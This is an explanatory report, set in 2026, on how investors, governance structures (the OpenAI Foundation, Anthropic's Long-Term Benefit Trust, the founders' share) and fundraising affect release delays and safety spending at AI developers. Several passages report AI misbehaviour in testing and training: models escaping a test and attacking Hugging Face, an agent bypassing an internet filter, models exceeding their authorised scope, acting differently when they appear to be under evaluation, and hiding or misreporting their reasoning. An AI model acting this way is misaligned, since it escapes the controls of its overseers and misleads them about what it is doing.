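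The closest documented case of investors pressing an AI developer over a safety policy involves Anthropic. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted four leading laboratories to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused. The Standard's *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use sources say* reported that the company's safeguards would have stopped the government from using its models to target weapons autonomously or conduct domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

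Anthropic's investors disagreed about what to do. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that some hurried to contain the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met the defence secretary and declined to take Anthropic's side. On 4 March, Albergotti (2026) observed in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that the company's most prominent backers were noticeably quiet. The same day, an industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia sent a letter expressing concern about the Pentagon's decision.

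Asking a company to calm a dispute is different from asking it to drop a safeguard, though a compromise might have required Anthropic to drop one. The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The investors probably worried more that other customers might avoid a company with that designation. Their pressure does not seem to have ended the dispute. A federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic was still fighting the designation when it prepared to list in November.

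### What the duties of a public benefit corporation add

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Neither the statute nor court rulings specify how directors should choose when these conflict.

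Directors of ordinary companies can also give up some profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest or occasional. Fried and Reiter explain that the special form lets directors make large, open and lasting sacrifices. It therefore protects a manager who wants to delay a model but does little to make a reluctant one do so, because directors can usually defend any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment might approve.

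Few people can sue over how directors balance competing interests. Under Delaware law, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth about $25 billion. At Anthropic's closing price on 3 December, about 16,500 shares would meet the $2 million threshold. Listing gave many more of Anthropic's investors the right to sue. Members of the public have no such right, even though the company exists partly for their benefit. They can sue for damages if a product injures them, but not to make directors give their interests more weight.

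A public benefit corporation can normally become an ordinary company if its board and the holders of a majority of the votes agree to change the charter. Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for only about a year before it did so, according to Gadinis (2026). He adds that a company's legal form determines who has authority over safety but not how they use it.

Public benefit status does not oblige anyone to invest either. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that the company's status could cause some investors to discount its stock. A duty that lets directors put safety first can therefore make it more expensive to raise money, and the lower share price can restore some of the pressure on directors that the duty removed.

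### Who controls the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies go further than the law requires by giving control of the board to a body that outside shareholders do not elect. This body is the Foundation at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's seven founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The table combines Fried and Reiter's description of OpenAI with what Anthropic disclosed for its listing.

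| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| What outside shareholders can do | Remove up to a third of directors in a year, if holders of two-thirds of the non-Foundation votes agree | Cast up to 49.9% of votes on three directors and most other matters |
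| Who can stop a release on safety grounds | Managers, the board and the Foundation's safety committee | Managers and the board |

Outside shareholders have limited power to remove directors at OpenAI. In October 2025 the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and employees 47%. If votes matched those stakes, the two-thirds of non-Foundation votes needed to remove a director would be about 49% of the total, so the other investors and employees could not have done it without Microsoft. Even if Microsoft had joined them, the Foundation could have chosen the replacement immediately.

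### The Foundation and the attorneys general

The 2025 terms are strictest on safety and security questions, where the charter of OpenAI's business requires directors to consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. Directors are not liable for any resulting loss, so a shareholder who lost money because of a safety delay would have little basis for a lawsuit.

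The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The Foundation can veto changes to the company's public purpose. The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who act against the mission or if the committee fails to do its job.

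Outside shareholders cannot change these terms by themselves, so this limit is the most firmly protected. But the terms are meant to check nearly the same people who apply them. Jesse Fried told Gioino that almost every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and that Altman selected the current board. Critics also noticed that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thought this mattered little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to look after safety.

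Most academic critics expect bodies like the Foundation to do too little. An unsigned 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Fried and Reiter cite, concluded that a drift towards profit may be inevitable and described employee shareholders as a strong force behind it. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir think public-interest directors have mostly symbolic influence, because they lack shareholders' backing and have no money to offer or withhold.

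Fried and Reiter reply that such bodies can also do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell there, and in 2025 it spun off its whole ice cream business. OpenAI's board also ended up with less influence over safety after it dismissed Altman. In both cases, the board's formal power to overrule investors lasted only until the board used it against a determined opponent, though two cases are not enough to establish a rule, and an ice cream company has little in common with an AI laboratory.

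The 2025 terms don't require investors to supply money. Fried said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. A low valuation would then weaken the Foundation before it affected any safety budget. The investors who hesitated over OpenAI's autumn 2026 round seem to have had reasons other than its structure. Even so, if OpenAI urgently needed cash, it would have a strong argument for changing the agreement, and the two attorneys general would have to weigh the Foundation's powers against the company's survival.

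### The Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's Trust has less direct power than OpenAI's Foundation. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace the directors who could. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the Trust's appointees have made up a majority of the board only since April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Narasimhan sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

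Before the listing, the most serious criticism of the Trust was that a large enough majority of investors could abolish it and remove the directors it had appointed, though Anthropic had not published all the details. Fried liked this arrangement because it would stop the trustees from going too far. Someone who cares about safety more than returns would object to it for the same reason, since the trustees would know that they risked their own removal if they imposed a very expensive delay.

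The new share structure seems to have moved the power to overrule the Trust away from outside investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving that power to the founders and employees together. Employees vote through special shares that carry no right to profits, and by his reading each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most influence to staff who will gain least from a higher share price, at least in proportion to what they own. Mowshowitz still saw the Trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

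Each founder who remains at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the special share, so four of the seven can decide the outcome. The seven together own about 1.7 billion shares, roughly 13% of the company, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Issuing new shares cannot reduce their 50.1% of the votes, and the arrangement makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders can therefore raise money by selling more of the company without the loss of control that founders of ordinary start-ups fear in a down round.

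The special share ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Ordinary shareholders would then have more say over the directors the Trust does not choose. But the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an investor could not replace all of those directors in one year.

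Neither the Trust nor the special share stops investors from withholding money. Anthropic's cash offers more protection. Its cash at the end of September plus the money it raised in November comes to about $237 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion it must pay for purchases and leases within twelve months. If Anthropic's sales collapsed and it used up this cash, its founders would still control the votes, but they would have to ask the same investors for more money.

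Time reported that in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. His answer was meant to reassure investors that their money was safe, but it can also be read as support for the critics. A board that could never put investors' money at risk for the sake of safety could not take the most drastic measures, such as permanently stopping work on a dangerous model.

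Another criticism of both companies' rules is that, however strong, they do not bind rivals. When one developer gives up a profitable product for safety reasons, rivals without such rules can rush to sell something similar, so Fried and Reiter expect little benefit from mission guardians at only one or two firms. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Neither shareholders nor founders could abolish the committee, but investors could still refuse to fund a firm whose committee they disliked.

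### Founder control is only as good as the founders

The founders' votes protect Anthropic's safety spending from outside shareholders, but the founders could still cut it themselves. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Outside shareholders have little power to make him keep or break this promise. Anthropic had already dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

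Founders may have their own reasons to move quickly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones and believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic also says it will not slow down alone. A founder who believes that a safer company has to stay ahead of more reckless ones could cut a test short without any pressure from investors. Some safety advocates distrust the founders. An open letter published in the week of the listing accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

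The founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 243 million shares, worth roughly $29 billion at the 3 December price, so a $10 fall in the share price costs each of them about $2.4 billion on paper. They have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, so each would personally bear about $0.5 billion of that loss. The pledge weakens their personal reason to protect the share price, though founders who want their donations to do a lot of good may still care about the loss on the shares they give away.

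Founders can also use their votes to block shareholders who want more safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic spreads this power among seven people, so one founder who stops caring about safety cannot decide alone. If four of the seven stopped caring, outside shareholders could not outvote them, and the Trust would have to act through the directors it appoints.

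## How fundraising bears on release dates

Managers usually set a model's release date without asking shareholders. They still know roughly what a delay would cost, and a firm about to sell shares has an extra reason to avoid one.

### What a month's delay costs

A developer that holds back a finished model for a month loses some sales, may lose customers to rivals, and may have to sell shares at a lower price when it next raises money.

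A delayed release loses only the sales the new model would have added, because the older models go on selling. Interfax-Ukraine put OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion, or $3.3 billion a month. If a new model would have added 10% to that, a month's delay would cost $330 million in sales. The firm would also save the cost of serving those customers, so at a gross margin of 44%, PitchBook's estimate for Anthropic, it would lose about $145 million in gross profit.

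Customers who leave may stay away for much longer than a month. If customers who bring in 1% of OpenAI's revenue moved to a rival for a year, OpenAI would lose $400 million in sales. Many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contracts, and two customers brought in nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to NDTV Profit. The risk of losing customers depends on how close rivals are. Dario Amodei thinks US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A firm with a three-month lead would lose a third of it by waiting a month.

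To see how delaying a release could affect the next funding round, suppose a firm worth $1.25 trillion is about to raise $20 billion, as OpenAI was in late 2026, and the delay makes investors value it 10% lower.

| | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation before the money | $1,250 billion | $1,125 billion |
| New investors' share of the firm | 1.57% | 1.75% |

The existing holders lose $125 billion on paper. But they hand the new investors only an extra 0.17% of the firm, which is worth about $2 billion. If the valuation later recovers, they get the $125 billion back and lose only the $2 billion for good. When the round is small compared with the firm, the permanent loss is roughly:

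permanent loss = money raised × d ÷ (1 − d)

Here d is the fraction by which the valuation falls. A small laboratory is more exposed than the large firm. If it raises $50 million and a delay cuts its valuation from $200 million to $180 million, its shareholders lose $20 million on paper and about $4 million permanently. The permanent loss is over a fifth of the paper loss, compared with under 2% for the large firm.

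A 10% fall would usually be an overreaction to a month's delay. If the delay merely postponed all the firm's future cash by a month, and investors discounted that cash at 12% a year, the firm's value would fall by about 0.9%, or $12 billion. A larger fall makes sense only if the firm also loses customers for good, or if investors take the delay as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

Even so, managers and shareholders will probably respond to the $125 billion. A shareholder with $1 billion of shares who plans to sell soon would lose $100 million from the lower price, and less than $2 million from the larger stake given to the new investors. Funds have to record the lower price, lenders may ask for more security, and employees' options lose value. An owner who plans to hold the shares for ten years can ignore most of this, but a firm that hopes to list within months has many owners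 who are waiting to sell.

Whether safety tests look worthwhile can depend on the figure used for their cost. If a month of tests cut the chance of a $1,000 billion accident by 0.5 percentage points, it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. That would justify the tests if the month cost $2 billion, but would fall far short if it cost $125 billion.

A funding round can also make managers more careful, because an accident just before the money arrives could ruin the deal. If a hurried release had a 2% chance of causing an incident that halved the valuation, holders would lose an average of $12.5 billion, about as much as they would lose by waiting a month.

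### Reports of hurried testing at OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish a new set of tests for the model GPT-4o in about a week to meet a May launch date. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

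In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, down from months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods. That is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can repeat, but much less so for work in which people have to think up new ways to misuse a model.

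Neither account shows that investors caused the hurry. Both newspapers described pressure from launch dates or competitors, and GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI's next large funding round closed five months after that release. By the time of the Financial Times report, OpenAI had secured its $40 billion round of March 2025, and SoftBank's condition for paying in full concerned the company's legal form. Still, a firm that wants a high valuation needs models that keep up with its rivals', so competition and fundraising both give managers a reason to release quickly, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

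Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before any release. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tests have also become harder to interpret. Anthropic told investors that some of its models behaved differently when they appeared to recognise that they were being evaluated. An extra month of the same tests may therefore achieve less than it would have in 2024, and a firm could test at length before release while taking large risks in training.

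### Decisions to hold back in 2026

Most decisions that became public in 2026 favoured caution. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent in another training run bypassed a filter on internet access on 20 September, OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had postponed releases and paused training, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*.

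OpenAI shelved the model while it was asking investors for $30 billion. Its target valuation then fell by 11%, close to the fall in the worked example. The missing model may not explain the drop, because some investors already found the price too high. Hindustan Times also mentioned worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections.

OpenAI also cited safety as its reason for delaying its listing. According to Rai, Altman told Fortune in September that going public at this stage would be "ill-advised". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* instead attributes the delay to Anthropic's listing, but Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing two months before Anthropic's shares began trading.

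Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had limited the release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and had potentially given up near-term revenue. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. The delay did not seem to bother investors, who paid 2.3 times as much per share in May, while Anthropic was still holding the model back, as in February. An unreleased model may even raise a company's valuation if investors take it as a sign of what the company can build.

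Anthropic's latest delay is to the training of its next model. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

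The delay loses Anthropic few sales at first, because customers could not have bought the model for months anyway. This makes it weaker evidence against investor pressure than a shelved release would be. The critic at techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its listing. He still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

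| Decision | What came shortly before | Fundraising at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o after about a week of new tests, May 2024 | A rival's conference was due the next day | A round closed five months later |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | The model showed advanced hacking abilities | Rounds in February and May |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | It was about to seek $30 billion |
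| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An agent evaded a filter, and the new model exceeded its scope in tests | It was seeking $30 billion |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, autumn 2026 | No incident, by its own account | It was preparing to list |

Both companies chose caution several times while raising money or about to raise it, which counts against the idea that fundraising always speeds up releases. But the published record may make them look more careful than they are, because a firm can announce its own delays, while outsiders learn about a rushed test only if someone leaks it.

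### Incidents, regulators and liability

Incidents explain OpenAI's choices better than fundraising does. Each pause came within weeks of an incident and covered the kind of work that had gone wrong. Investors who only wanted a higher valuation would have preferred that OpenAI release the new model, although some may have feared a scandal more than a delay.

Anthropic's training delay fits this explanation less well. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. But on 9 October Anthropic had described cases in which Claude went beyond its authorised tasks during testing, so incidents may have influenced the decision indirectly.

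Fear of regulation is also a plausible explanation. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German site aktiencheck.de, reported that the investment site Motley Fool thought investors were relieved when the delay became public because it eased their worries about new rules. But the US government has also punished caution, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in September a divided appeals panel upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, despite the August ruling in its favour. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

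Liability can explain some of these decisions, depending on the size of the harm. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company knows whom to sue. The damage would normally be far less than $1 trillion, so the developer's owners would have to pay for all of it, which gives them a good financial reason to hold back a model like Mythos. They have less reason to worry about harm that exceeds the value of their company. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

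Leaders' beliefs also matter. Nolan noted that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that would have a reason to delay a training run even if no investor, court or regulator were watching. But Amodei also believes that Anthropic has to stay near the front, so his estimate of the risk would not settle how long to wait.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

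From 2023 Anthropic had a policy of pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

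The reasoning is that when a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on. Suppose a careful firm's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 3% chance. A pause would halve the careful firm's risk but let the rival finish its model first. If only the first model of its kind is dangerous, the pause raises the total risk from 1% to 3%. If both firms will build their models anyway and each adds its own risk, the pause lowers the total from about 4% to 3.5%. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends on how much being first matters, and nobody has measured that. Even a careless developer can use this argument if it considers its rivals worse.

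Anthropic also raised money in February, and a promise to stop work for an unknown period is awkward to explain to investors. There is no direct evidence that investors asked for the change, and Semafor's headline attributed it to a wish "to avoid slowing development". But the change makes it harder for managers to resist investors. A chief executive who has made a public promise can tell an impatient shareholder that the company has no choice, whereas without one, shareholders can try to talk him out of each pause.

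The news site Transformer was too pessimistic when it called the change the end of voluntary pauses. Both companies later paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals, but they most want a slowdown that applies to everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. In November Amodei asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He also wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, with an exception for safety work. OpenAI's Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

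A delay costs each firm much less if all the firms delay together than if it delays alone. Customers have no newer model to switch to, and investors have less reason to mark down one firm relative to the others. In the worked example, the loss might shrink from $125 billion to $12 billion, which is the loss from receiving the same cash a month later.

Sceptics see a commercial motive. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post about Anthropic's June statement, called it "pretty convenient" for a company to have its competitors stop while it has billions of dollars coming in. A common pause would hurt small laboratories more. A three-month pause would use up a sixth of the cash of a laboratory with no product and 18 months of funding. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, which the critic at techtrenches.dev described as a pledge it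 would never have to keep. He accepts that the November delay does not depend on rivals, though Anthropic still decides when it ends.

Mowshowitz's view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice because of circumstances. Safety and self-interest are compatible motives, because a rule can make the world safer and also suit the companies that are ahead.

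A US law would still not cover foreign rivals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a particular jurisdiction. Amodei estimates that US firms are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A wait of two or three months would use up a sixth to a half of that lead, and a law requiring that wait for every new generation of models would do so each time. American investors would then have some reason to lower their valuations of all US developers.

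### The Axios report and the fall in Anthropic's shares

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios investigation published on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, some of which had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

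An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither reply directly addressed the fear about profits, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* made the same observation about the executives. The article also noted that Axios had not named the employees.

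The number of sources makes it likely that the fear is real and fairly common. But the investigation gives no example of an investor demanding a release or an executive overruling a decision to wait, and it describes two companies that are holding models back. The employees were mostly predicting what their employers would do under pressure, and that pressure could grow. If a developer spends billions of dollars on a model it cannot sell, it has to pay for the next one from sales of older models or from new investment. Some of Mills's sources suggested keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling products built with them, which would recover some of the revenue.

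Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offering price for the first time on the same day. Axios published at 5:45 a.m. New York time. By 7:13 a.m. Reuters was reporting that the shares were below $83 in trading before the market opened, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) shows. Soon after the opening they were down 5.4%, and later that morning the fall reached 7%, Dina reported. The timing would fit a reaction to Axios, but investors had several other reasons to sell:

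- Technology shares had been falling for days, and the main US share indexes had dropped sharply the week before.
- Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off as quickly as they had hoped. Rising interest rates threatened to make data centres more expensive.
- Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November after a brief leadership crisis. He favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt and which compete with Claude on price.
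- A filing late on 23 November revealed that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks running the offering.
- Those banks had used their option to buy extra shares, which raised the size of the offering from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. They therefore had less reason to support the price by buying shares in the market.
- Some employees and other insiders were already free to sell part of their holdings.
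- The offering price may simply have been too high. Facebook's shares fell below theirs on the second day of trading in 2012.

Most of these come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. A week later, according to CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price*, Reuters attributed much of the fall to investors' mood about AI spending and the trouble at Nvidia, and said the Amodeis' sales had added pressure.

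The figures are weak evidence that the Axios report caused the fall. The shares fell 5.4% to $82.78, so they had closed the day before at about $87.50, already 10% below their first close. They had also lost 8.5% on their second day of trading without any such report, so a 5.4% drop was not unusual for them. A proper test would subtract the movement of other AI companies' shares and examine trading in the minutes after 5:45 a.m. Even that would be difficult, because the shares had traded for only three days, too short a time to know how much they normally moved.

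A second, imperfect test came six days later, on 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay and the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. Shareholders who thought caution would ruin the company could have sold that day, but evidently too few did to stop the rise. The announcement probably did not cause the rise. AI shares were generally recovering, and funds that track MSCI's global share indexes had to buy Anthropic's stock by the close because MSCI was adding it that day. Motley Fool said the essay was not driving the price.

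## What happened to safety budgets at AI developers

AI developers announce some delays, but they publish very little about their safety spending. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research. By most accounts OpenAI did not keep it, although its valuation was rising.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

Anthropic's prospectus does not appear to report safety as a separate expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the company's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls mostly under research and development, along with training new models. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

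Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its computing bill. That figure probably includes most of the computing cost of safety research and testing. Filters that screen customers' requests run while Claude is answering, so their cost probably counts as part of serving customers.

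Anthropic also warned investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Even Anthropic's accountants might struggle to separate the safety spending in that expense from the cost of repairing a product.

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November and added new text on AI safety (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). It also updated its costs, reporting operating expenses of $34.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $2.1 billion for its donation programme (CNN Chile, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, 2026). Investors apparently cannot find a comparable figure for what Anthropic spends on making its models safe.

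Anthropic expects to spend more on public-benefit work. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) mentions a $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on economies and society in partnership with governments. This research may be useful, but it does little to prevent an accident. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), Anthropic said in May that its new funding would support safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), more computing power, and product growth. That description does not show what share of the budget would go to safety, which could be 1% or 30%.

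### Counts and grades by outsiders

Some outsiders have estimated how many people work on safety instead of how much is spent on it. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as policy. He listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many people each employed. The result depends heavily on whom he counted at large companies, where the same engineer may do both safety and product work in one week.

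Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170% from a year earlier, Financial Express reported. If its safety staff had only doubled in that time, their share of the workforce would have fallen by about a quarter.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies on subjects such as risk assessment and governance, using the companies' public documents and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest grade the panel gave. The panel judged what companies do and disclose, not what they spend, so a company might improve its grade by publishing more about its existing work.

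### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a project called superalignment, which aimed to find ways within four years to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led the project. OpenAI said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" (quoted in Laptop Mag, *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*, 2024).

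The words "secured to date" limited OpenAI's promise to a share of the computing power ("compute") it had bought or reserved by July 2023. The promised amount was therefore fixed and would become easier to provide as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total.

OpenAI never told the team when it would get this computing power, according to a source who spoke to Fortune (2024). The schedule could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year without breaking its promise.

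Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received close to 20%. Its share came from OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, so the team had to keep arguing for it, probably against colleagues who had products to launch. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, according to reports summarised by Quartz.

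The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of the magazine's 18-month investigation. That would fall far short of what OpenAI promised unless it had planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, and the team lasted less than a year.

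Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 17 May, according to Fortune (2024), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved their team and would merge it into its broader research. By late August at least eight more researchers had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI and now had only about 16. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, a rival developer.

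Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. That summer OpenAI told a group of US senators that it still intended to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. That claim is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence. The broader reading also makes the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI could count tests and filters that it needs anyway to sell its products.

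OpenAI partly replaced the superalignment team with more supervision. In late May 2024 its board created a safety and security committee, the forerunner of the Foundation's committee. A committee can demand more tests, but it does not do the long-term research that the team was set up to do. OpenAI also had a mission alignment team and a programme to prepare for human-level AI. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026), a critical personal blog, lists the heads of both among the senior people OpenAI lost. OpenAI does not publish what share of its computing power now goes to safety.

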